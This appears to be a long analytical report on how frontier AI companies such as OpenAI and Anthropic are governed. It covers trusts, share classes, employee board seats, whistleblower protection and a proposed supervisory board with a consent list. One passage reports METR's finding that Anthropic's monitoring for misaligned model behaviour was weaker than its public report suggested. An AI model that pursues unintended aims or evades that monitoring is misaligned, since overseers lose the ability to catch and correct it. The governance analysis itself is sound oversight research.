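1. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards.
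2. Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The Safety and Security Committee can step in.

At OpenAI, a model release apparently goes ahead unless the committee objects, whereas managers at a German company would have to wait for the supervisory board to agree if releases were on its consent list. If OpenAI's committee doesn't object because it hears of a problem late or reads only a reassuring summary, it has in effect approved the model.

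The foundation's weakness is its limited independence from the business. Many of its directors also sit on the business's board, so they would have to remove themselves to replace that whole board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the commercial board, so he can hear what its directors hear without having to answer for the company's revenue.

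The foundation also gains from the company's growth. In the example of the delayed AI model, a foundation with a 26% stake would bear $104 million of the $400 million cost, which it could otherwise have spent on its charitable work. The expected damage of $1 billion is much larger, so a foundation that cared about strangers would still choose the delay. But it would have a reason to hope the safety staff were wrong.

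Aprill considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have given out grants. She also says it is very hard to tell how well such a company is governed, because it has to publish so little. The memorandum is only about a year old. If a committee used it against Altman's wishes, it would be opposing someone whose staff once got him reinstated within a week.

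### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic began with a concern about who directors answer to. In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it causes them, but the general public cannot. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may weigh the public's interests, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue its directors. The company therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", a trust whose members would have no financial interest in Anthropic.

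Anthropic has since gone public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its flotation had closed, with investors buying 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all. These investors got very little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US law requires before such a sale, sets out five classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026) explains how they work in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

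| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
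| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. The founders can win any general vote on their own if most of them agree. Suppose a shareholder proposes an outside safety audit, and the Class A votes divide 70 to 30 in favour. If at least four of the seven founders oppose the audit, the result is:

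for: 0.7 × 49.9% ≈ 34.9%

against: 0.3 × 49.9% + 50.1% ≈ 65.1%

If most of the founders cannot agree on a position, their share of the vote is split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide the outcome. In this case, the audit passes with 70%.

The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining in their joint company. According to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so outside shareholders would need years to change the board. The trust's share has no expiry date.

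Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The pledge weakens the founders' financial interest in a quick release but does not remove it, since each would still have about $4 billion.

Two founders also sit on the board they help to elect. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and chair of the board. German law would bar both from a supervisory board. But an American board has the authority to run the company, so Anthropic's directors could order a delay or a repair instead of only refusing consent.

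### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), the trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, is on that committee. KSL notes that she can serve because the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from the stock exchange's usual rule that such committees be independent. Advance notice gives her time to object before the trustees choose someone who may have to restrain her, though it does not give the committee a veto.

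Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He said the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could have helped preserve the mission, or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

Four of the trust's five places are filled. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence and technology. None of them made a career in AI research. In 2023 the trustees included Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance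 body, not an AI safety body".

Like supervisory board members at German banks who know little about finance, the trustees may miss what matters in a safety report. But they don't have to judge the report themselves if they choose directors who can. A former central banker also knows a good deal about supervising institutions that resist oversight.

Anthropic says that the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, but a trustee may still hope to work there later. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did the company any favours as a trustee. Still, the other trustees now know that a senior post can follow,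 and a trustee who wanted one would have a reason to avoid antagonising the chief executive. Anthropic could easily adopt a waiting period before trustees can join the company, like the one for EU bank regulators' staff. It would lose much less expertise that way than by banning the promotion of its own managers to the board.

### How a warning could become a decision

The trust cannot halt a model in the way that OpenAI's committee can, at least on the public evidence. Suppose the safety staff think a release is dangerous and the trustees hear about it. They could act in these steps:

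1. The trustees take the matter to the four directors they elected.
2. If those directors agree, they outvote the other three and order a delay.
3. If the directors disagree, the trustees replace some of them, and the new directors vote.
4. If the chief executive ignores the order, the board dismisses him.

This could work for a slow-moving problem. It looks much too slow if the trustees hear of the danger three days before a launch.

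The second step also needs all four directors. In October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. The other three were held by Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Until the trust filled the empty seat, there were three directors on each side, so its directors could not outvote the others and a vote could tie. Under the charter in force before the flotation, the chief executive would normally break the tie, whereas on a German supervisory board the casting vote never belongs to a manager.

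The rules on what the trustees must be told are only partly public. The charter, as loops describes it, entitled them to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, added a requirement more useful for oversight. Before deploying a model that had gone through the policy's full capability assessment, executives were to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust. Both would then see the evidence before deployment, but they would get it from the executives who had already decided to deploy.

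The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, Kahn reports, and have a regular chance to address the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, closes with about two pages of commentary from the trust.

The board has its own safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither works for Anthropic, so the committee would satisfy the EU's rule for banks, but neither is an AI specialist. Narasimhan's experience in the drug industry may still be useful, because drug companies must test their products for harm before selling them and sometimes have to abandon one after spending heavily on it. However, two people are very few for this job, and they too will depend on what the staff bring them.

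It is also unclear whether a disputed release would reach the board. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) writes that the filing shows who can pause a release, and tells investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. But Frazier did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board. Both could be right if the people who can pause a release are mostly executives. In that case, the directors would have to find out about the dispute and claim the decision.

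### How the trust could lose its power

From the start, sufficiently large majorities of Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The majority they needed would rise as the trust's power grew. Anthropic described this arrangement in 2023 as a "failsafe" for an experimental structure. Lawyers who had helped design the trust gave the same account in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

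Critics worried at the time that investors would use the failsafe. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* also pointed to a clause that lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough equity for long enough, enforce the trust agreement. Without the text of the agreement, outsiders could not tell what thresholds shareholders had to meet to use the failsafe or enforce the agreement.

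The flotation has changed who could threaten the trust. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to Zinner, but their Class N shares have no vote on general matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees would presumably vote through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on a few special matters.

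A similar alliance between staff and a chief executive defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023. The staff there had to threaten to leave, whereas the same alliance at Anthropic would have a lawful procedure, which is less chaotic but gives the trustees less to bargain with. The trust is strong against outside investors but much weaker against the company's own people, who initiate most of the decisions a mission guardian would want to stop.

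Some of the rules remained secret until at least late October. A Wall Street Journal report, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. loops reads the charter as giving the trustees notice of such decisions and leaving them to act through their directors. Both accounts could be right if the unpublished agreements contain a veto. But if safety staff have never heard of the veto, it would do little to encourage them to bring a warning to the trustees.

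If the trust's share ever passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, KSL reports. But those provisions tell directors to balance several interests, and an unscrupulous owner would probably find directors willing to balance them in the owner's favor.

### Companies without a guardian

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each have a single board that shareholders elect, and the founders of both companies hold shares with extra votes. This arrangement is fairly common. According to figures Lichtenberg quotes, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Far fewer companies have a body like Anthropic's trust, which elects most of the board but has no claim on the profits.

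If Meta's safety staff objected to a release, their objection would go up through the managers to Mark Zuckerberg, who is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the votes that elect it. The other directors could argue with him, but they could not expect to win if he insisted. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts and accounts and has no power over AI models.

The one advantage of this arrangement is that a founder with that much power can delay a product for as long as he likes, and impatient investors can't remove him for it. Zuckerberg does very well on the tests of power and information, since he can stop anything and ask anybody in the company what they know. He completely fails the test of independence, because he would be checking his own decision.

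The companies rank differently on their written safety policies. In the December 2025 scoring of 12 companies' safety frameworks, Anthropic was among those that scored no more than 25% for a board risk committee, far behind OpenAI. Anthropic's trust elects directors but is not a board committee. Anthropic's prospectus now lists such a committee, so the company might well score higher if the frameworks were scored again.

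### Outside reviews in the autumn of 2026

In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a check on Anthropic's own reporting, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models were at low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

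In November METR used internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

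Five days after METR published the estimate, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for this kind of progress. The company said it was relying on its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. It is hard to know whether METR's work prompted the statement.

These reviews matter because the trustees and directors presumably read the same risk reports, or summaries of them. If METR is right, someone who relied on the August report would have underestimated how much research was speeding up. Unlike Wirecard's auditor, METR provided a second source, since it saw internal evidence and reached a different conclusion. But Anthropic decided what METR could see. It also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version of the November assessment, saying that the evidence could help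 other developers go faster. That concern may justify keeping the evidence from competitors but wouldn't justify keeping it from the trustees, and it isn't clear whether the trustees have read the full version.

### A dropped pledge and a six-week delay

Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the policy's key sentence, which says that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safeguards. One critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

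The trustees and directors probably had some part in weakening the commitment. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and another senior officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. If Anthropic followed this rule, the board approved the weaker commitment and the trustees at least heard about it beforehand. They may have been persuaded by the reasonable argument that a company that stops alone could fall behind less careful rivals, or they may have gone along with what management wanted. An outsider cannot tell which without a record of what the trustees asked and what they were told.

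Anthropic slowed down on its own a month after the October filing, which Mowshowitz had taken to mean that it would not. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He wrote that no incident had prompted this. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

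The chief executive announced the delay, and there is no clear public sign that the trustees or the safety and risk committee asked for it, though they may have pressed for it in private. Either way, the delay is weak evidence about the strength of Anthropic's oversight, because oversight is needed most when the chief executive does not want to wait.

A longer delay would be harder to afford. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The flotation and a concurrent private share sale raised about $117 billion after costs, so a six-week delay does not endanger the company. But if growth stalled, these commitments would give its managers a strong reason to release whatever was ready.

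### Guardians who overreach and guardians who yield

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter warn of the opposite danger, that an insulated oversight body may do too much. Fried's example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that an independent board would protect its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states objected, and seven withdrew almost $1 billion in pension money from Unilever. Fried, who had assumed that nobody would ever copy the arrangement, told Fortune that the board's members could do what they liked to Unilever and "couldn't easily be removed".

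The argument has force against any guardian that does not pay for its own mistakes. In the example of the delayed model, waiting is worthwhile only if the expected damage exceeds the lost profit:

chance of disaster × $100 billion > $400 million

which means a chance above 0.4%. The safety staff's estimate of 1% clears that bar. But trustees who would be blamed for a disaster, and would lose nothing from a delay, might also stop a model with a 0.1% chance of causing one. The public would then wait two months for something useful to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. A guardian that did this repeatedly could push customers towards a less careful competitor.

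Ben & Jerry's also illustrates the opposite worry, that a board may be hard to remove and still be unable to stop the owner. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream there. The independent board, which could not easily be removed, sued and then settled, but the sale stood because Unilever controlled the assets.

At a frontier AI company, guardians who yield look like a greater risk than guardians who stop products without good reason. An unnecessary delay mostly wastes money and time, but a release that goes badly wrong may be impossible to undo. There is also more evidence of guardians yielding than of their stopping products needlessly. OpenAI's directors are hard to classify, because many of the employees who signed the letter thought that dismissing Altman was itself an overreach. Under either interpretation, the staff decided the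 outcome, and Anthropic's staff now have some votes too.

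## Would employee seats strengthen oversight at an AI company?

The staff of an AI company can already force its board to reverse a decision, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 by threatening to leave. But that threat works only when nearly everyone agrees, and it usually comes after the board has decided. Before the board votes on a release, an employee representative on the board could raise a concern that few colleagues share, such as the safety staff's worry about the model.

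### Why staff might make good overseers

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, makes the case for giving AI companies' employees more say. They work closest to the technology, so they may spot a flaw before managers do and can tell which repairs would work. They also have less pride at stake in changing their minds than managers do. The essay suggests they could press for an elected representative on the board or a works council to advise executives.

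AI companies also find their best researchers very hard to replace. One technologist cited in the essay said that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and star researchers were getting packages of $5 million or more a year. Researchers whom several rivals would readily hire can be more independent of the chief executive than Wirecard's department heads, who had reason to fear for their jobs if they spoke up.

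According to the same essay, probably no single employee could stop the release of a risky model, because the company's leaders control the budgets. One worker director couldn't stop the release either, but could make the rest of the board hear the objection.

### What employees have asked for

In November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. One of their demands was a board seat for an employee representative. Google dropped compulsory arbitration of harassment claims but did not create the seat.

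In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed the promise in February 2025. The employees had enough power to win the promise, but they had no vote on whether managers could withdraw it.

The AI workers who signed the 2024 open letter on the right to warn asked for less than a board seat. They wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and a promise that companies would not punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

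The most organised effort is now at Google DeepMind in London. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google would let the union Prospect recruit there, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, says that on 12 November two other unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked a government committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A union official accused management of treating earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while the company said it had acted in good faith.

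Much of the anger concerns military work. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) expected a vote soon among about 1,200 employees. Steinhorn reported that the organisers want the right to refuse, on ethical grounds, projects such as technology that would let governments kill civilians indiscriminately.

A right to refuse work on a project protects an employee's conscience, but it may not stop the project. If 15 engineers on a team of 60 refuse, managers can find 15 others. An employee director could challenge the project itself, but British law gives employees no general right to board seats. A seat on the board of DeepMind's British company would also give employees little influence if Alphabet's board in California made the decisions.

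### How many seats politicians and campaigners propose

American proposals for employee seats come from both the left and the right. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), a Senate staff report from Bernie Sanders's office, recommends that workers at all large corporations elect at least 45% of directors. American Compass, a conservative think tank, would start by having a works council or union choose one or two worker representatives for the board.

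Two other proposals are specific to AI companies. In October 2026, U.S. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, published the outline of a National AI Charter Act, which is a framework and not yet a bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends that AI companies try codetermination, but does not set a number of seats.

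| Proposal | Seats for employees or unions | On a board of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Senator Bernie Sanders | At least 45% | Four |
| American Compass | One or two at first | One or two |
| Jayapal's framework | One union representative, alongside a safety specialist and a public-interest advocate | One, plus the other two |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Some, with no set share | Depends on the company |

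The Sanders proposal would require four worker seats on a board of seven, a majority, because three would be only 43%. At Anthropic, a worker majority would end the trust's control of the board. The Senate report compares its proposal to Germany's system, but four worker directors out of seven on an American board, which can give managers orders, would have much more power than ten out of 20 at Volkswagen.

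The Senate report is mainly about workers who may lose their jobs to AI, whereas Jayapal's framework also covers dangerous models. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities and would need federal approval before release. The Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) compares this testing to the rules for nuclear materials. Each company would also have a chief safety officer who reports to the board. Because a regulator would decide on releases, the three new directors would probably matter most earlier, when managers choose what to build and how much to spend on safety.

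Jayapal would give safety, labour and the public separate seats, which seems sensible because a union representative cannot be relied on to speak for all three.

The Collective Intelligence Project also suggests giving employees a say through their shares. When the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it created employee shares with ten times the normal votes per share. But under this method, employees with more shares get more votes, so a researcher with 10,000 shares would have 100 times as many votes as a support worker with 100. In a German board election, each would have one vote.

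Another suggestion, worker-run committees inside the company, could conflict with American labour law. American Compass explains that a 1935 law against company-controlled unions also rules out most works councils in workplaces without a union. Volkswagen wanted a works council at its Tennessee factory, so in 2014 it supported a union's campaign there, but the workers voted against the union. The ban covers bodies that deal with the employer over matters such as pay, hours and working conditions, so a committee that discussed only model safety might be lawful.

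### What the shares are worth

Employees of AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares, which gives them some of the same incentives as investors. The Senate report's proposal would strengthen those incentives by requiring large corporations to distribute at least 20% of their stock to workers. At the $20 billion company in the example of the delayed model, that would be $4 billion, or an average of $2 million per employee if the company had 2,000 employees.

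Suppose one of them is an engineer who owns exactly that much. Delaying the model would cost the company $400 million, or 2% of its value. Releasing it now would carry a 1% chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. In a disaster, the engineer would also lose their job and might miss out on $200,000 of pay while looking for a new one.

cost of delay: 2% × $2,000,000 = $40,000

expected cost of release: 1% × ($2,000,000 + $200,000) = $22,000

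The engineer is $18,000 better off, on average, if the company releases the model. A support worker with the same risk to their pay but only $20,000 in shares would lose $400 from the delay and $2,200 from the release, so they would be better off if the company waited. With these figures, employees are better off with early release if their shares are worth more than losing the job would cost them.

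Which employees get to vote therefore matters a lot. The Collective Intelligence Project wants to include everyone from elite engineers to testers and support staff, and this example gives a reason to do so. The project also concedes that employees will not necessarily act in the public interest, particularly when a small elite stands to gain a lot of money.

The sums are small compared with the engineer's wealth, and someone who really believed in a 1% chance of disaster might give up $18,000 to avoid it. But people with $2 million at stake may find it easier to believe that the safety staff are exaggerating. An engineer who plans to sell next month would also lose money from a delay but might have sold before any disaster.

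A company could require worker directors to sell their shares when they took office, but they would still depend on colleagues who held shares to re-elect them.

### Whom the staff would elect

Suppose that 120 of the 2,000 employees work on safety, and the staff elect four directors by proportional representation. A group can be sure of one seat only if it has more than a fifth of the votes:

2,000 ÷ (4 + 1) = 400 votes

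The safety staff would need at least 281 colleagues to join them. A candidate who promised better pay might win that many supporters more easily. American Compass found that, by two to one, American workers prefer an organisation that deals only with workplace issues to one that takes part in national politics. The think tank is reassured by this because it suggests that worker directors would not turn boards into political battlegrounds. The finding is less reassuring for mission oversight, since harm to people outside the company is not usually considered a workplace issue.

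AI researchers may be more concerned than other employees about harm to outsiders. Google's drone protest and the DeepMind union drive were both about such harm, and many people join these companies because of what they think AI will do to the world. But someone with strong convictions about AI may want to build it faster. According to the Brookings essay, some companies are tempted to hire only "true believers" who will be less critical.

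The people a dangerous model could harm would have no vote. Reserving seats for the public is one way the board could represent them. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests a board seat for a rotating council of experts and ordinary citizens.

Sanders has proposed a much more drastic measure for AI companies, a one-time tax that would transfer half their stock to a public fund. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, describes a seven-member commission to manage the fund, including one member for labour and one with expertise in AI safety. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that the commission would name the fund's representatives on each company's board. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article from his Senate office, Sanders promises the government "equal representation" on these boards.

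These directors would answer indirectly to voters rather than staff. But the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, partly as direct payments to citizens, so the public would have its own financial reason to want growth. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said in June that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

### When AI does more of the work

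AI does a growing share of the work at these companies, including much of the research, and this could weaken the case for employee seats. Researchers will have less leverage if the company can replace them with more computing power. If AI agents run the safety tests, employees may no longer be the first to see a problem. And if the company needs fewer engineers but keeps its sales staff, salespeople will make up a larger share of the employees who vote for board representatives.

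Laws with employee thresholds could also stop applying. A company with 450 employees and thousands of AI agents might have more influence than a carmaker but would be too small to be covered by Germany's one-third law.

The employees who remain might also become more cautious, because a better model could take their jobs. That would give a worker director a reason to support delaying a model whether it was safe or dangerous, and the other directors might then stop taking the worker director's objections seriously.

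### Directors and whistleblowers

Legal protection for whistleblowers is the main alternative to employee seats, and it gives people almost the opposite mix of knowledge and freedom.

| | Worker director | Employee whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | Board papers about the whole company | Mostly what their own job shows them |
| Whom they can tell | The other directors, and outsiders only where the law allows it | Regulators, and sometimes the public |
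| What they can do | Vote, and demand more information | Hope that somebody acts |
| Main risk | Colleagues outvote them and they must keep quiet | The company retaliates |

Worker directors have a duty of secrecy, so an employee who takes a warning to one may hear nothing back and assume the director ignored it.

American protection for AI whistleblowers is narrow. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It does not protect employees who go to a journalist. Employees in other roles, such as sales, would probably have to rely on other laws.

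The California law also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives boards some unfiltered information even without worker directors. But if a warning about a model arrives just after a quarterly update, the company could release the model before directors see the warning.

Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and it has covered Anthropic's staff since the company went public. The law protects an employee who reports a dangerous model only if the company misled investors about it. In May 2025, senators from both parties proposed broader protection for employees who report AI dangers.

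Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and it explicitly protects members of supervisory boards as well as employees. People who report a breach through the proper channels do not violate their duty of secrecy if they had reasonable grounds to think the report was necessary. A worker director who lost a vote on a release could therefore go to the regulator if the release seemed to break the AI Act. Going public is a last resort, mainly for cases where the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. If the release was reckless but legal, the director would probably have to stay silent.

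Contracts can discourage employees from using even the rights they have. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported in November that DeepMind staff were challenging a clause that bans them for life from disparaging the company, which they fear could silence warnings about AI. Google said it would ease the terms for new hires. British law already overrides clauses that block a legally protected disclosure, but an employee might need a lawyer to find out whether a particular warning qualifies.

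The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Worker Power and Voice in the AI Response* (2024) proposes that employees elect an "AI impact monitor" in workplaces that use AI to monitor or manage staff. The monitor would get paid time for training, collect complaints, help people report problems and pass anonymous data to regulators. An AI developer could adapt the idea by having staff elect a monitor to receive safety concerns. The monitor could bring those concerns to a worker director, and could discuss them more freely than the director because the monitor would not have seen the board's papers.

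### Which laws already reach AI developers

German law does not give employees seats on the boards of OpenAI or Anthropic, however many people the companies hire in Germany, because it covers only certain legal forms and both companies are American corporations. If one of them had a German subsidiary with more than 500 employees, the subsidiary would normally need worker directors. Those directors would supervise the German office, while the parent company would decide what to release.

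France requires employee directors at companies with at least 1,000 permanent employees in France, or 5,000 worldwide, at the end of two consecutive financial years. A board with up to eight members needs one, and a larger board needs two. The requirement applies to the *société anonyme*, the usual form for large listed companies. Mistral, the best-known French AI developer, was founded as a simplified joint-stock company (SAS), which the requirement does not cover. An SAS cannot list its shares on a regulated market, so Mistral would have to change form before listing in Paris, and the requirement could then apply.

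French works councils can also send delegates to board meetings, where they may speak but not vote. In an SAS, its articles determine which body the delegates attend. Attending could give staff early knowledge of a plan if that body makes the real decision.

China's revised company law has the lowest threshold of the three. Since July 2024, it has required companies with at least 300 employees to have an employee representative on the board of directors, unless their supervisory board includes one. As more companies abolish their supervisory boards, more will need an employee director. The law sets no minimum share of seats for employees, so one seat out of nine would be enough.

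This rule doesn't cover the parent boards of some of the largest Chinese developers. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, says in its annual filings that its listed parent is a Cayman Islands company, so the rule can apply to its subsidiaries in mainland China but not to the parent's board. Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, is a mainland company, so the rule does apply to its main board.

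An employee director in China may not be very independent. The country allows only one official union federation, under the Communist Party's leadership, and an employee would take a considerable risk by opposing a model release the government wanted.

### SAP's worker directors

SAP, which makes business software and employs more than 110,000 people, is the closest comparison among large software companies with long experience of worker directors. Its employees first elected members of its supervisory board in 1989, a year after it went public. Employee representatives now hold nine of the 18 seats, but the shareholders' side has the casting vote.

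SAP grew into one of Europe's most valuable companies with worker directors on its board, which is strong evidence that software companies can function with them. But SAP's products are much less likely than a frontier AI model to cause a sudden catastrophe, so its history provides less evidence about whether worker directors would stop a dangerous release.

SAP's staff have not been keen on unions. From 2020 to 2024, neither of the company's two main unions, IG Metall and ver.di, had a representative on the supervisory board. In 2006, when three IG Metall members tried to set up SAP's first works council, 91% of those voting at a staff meeting opposed starting the process. The three went to court, since German law guarantees the right to a council even if most staff oppose it. The election went ahead that June. More than 400 employees stood for 37 seats, and 65% of the workforce voted.

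## How would a two-tier board work at a frontier AI company?

Suppose a frontier AI company incorporated in Delaware, like Anthropic and OpenAI, wants a two-tier board. Its executives form the management board. A 12-member supervisory board appoints and dismisses them, and the company's most dangerous decisions need its approval. Four members represent the company's mission, four the investors and four the employees. No frontier AI company has this arrangement, but German boards and banks have already made many of the mistakes such a company would have to avoid.

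### Choosing and removing supervisors

| Members | Who appoints them | Who can remove them early |
|---|---|---|
| Four mission members | A foundation that holds one special share, with no claim on profits | The foundation |
| Four investor members | The ordinary shareholders | The ordinary shareholders |
| Four employee members | The staff, with one vote each | The staff, in a recall vote |

The chief executive has no say in who sits on the supervisory board. All 12 members serve a single six-year term, so none of them has to please anyone to be reappointed, and they may not work for the company for two years after leaving. The foundation must choose at least two people who have tested AI models themselves, because boards full of respected generalists did little to help Germany's state-owned banks.

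Investors would find much of this familiar. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms usually insist on board seats when they buy into a start-up, and that their shares often let them veto certain major decisions, which is something like a consent list. Employees have influenced appointments too, though only in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff sent a letter threatening to leave and naming two people they wanted as directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. Within days Taylor was chair of the new board. Elections would let staff choose directors without making such a threat.

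Each group can remove only its own members, so investors and employees cannot together dismiss a mission member who votes against a release. But nobody can easily correct a foundation that chooses badly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing any supervisor's independence by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension. The foundation should therefore receive a cash endowment at the start, because annual grants would make it depend on the managers and company shares would give it a reason to want early releases. Someone would still have to watch the foundation, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that no design can supply a final checker.

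### The AI consent list

Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor stop three things: training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases of models above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. A supervisory board's consent list could include these three and the decisions that shape them.

| Subject | When managers need consent |
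|---|---|
| Training | The run will use more computing power than any the board has approved |
| Testing | Before training ends, managers must propose the tests and the results that would stop a release |
| Release | The model is more capable than the last one to get a full review, or anyone will be able to download it |
| Agents | They will work outside a closed test environment with new permissions |
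| Safety policy | A change would weaken it |
| Staff | Managers want to dismiss the head of safety testing or internal audit, or cut their pay |
| Legal home | The company wants to move to another state or country, or transfer a model to another company |

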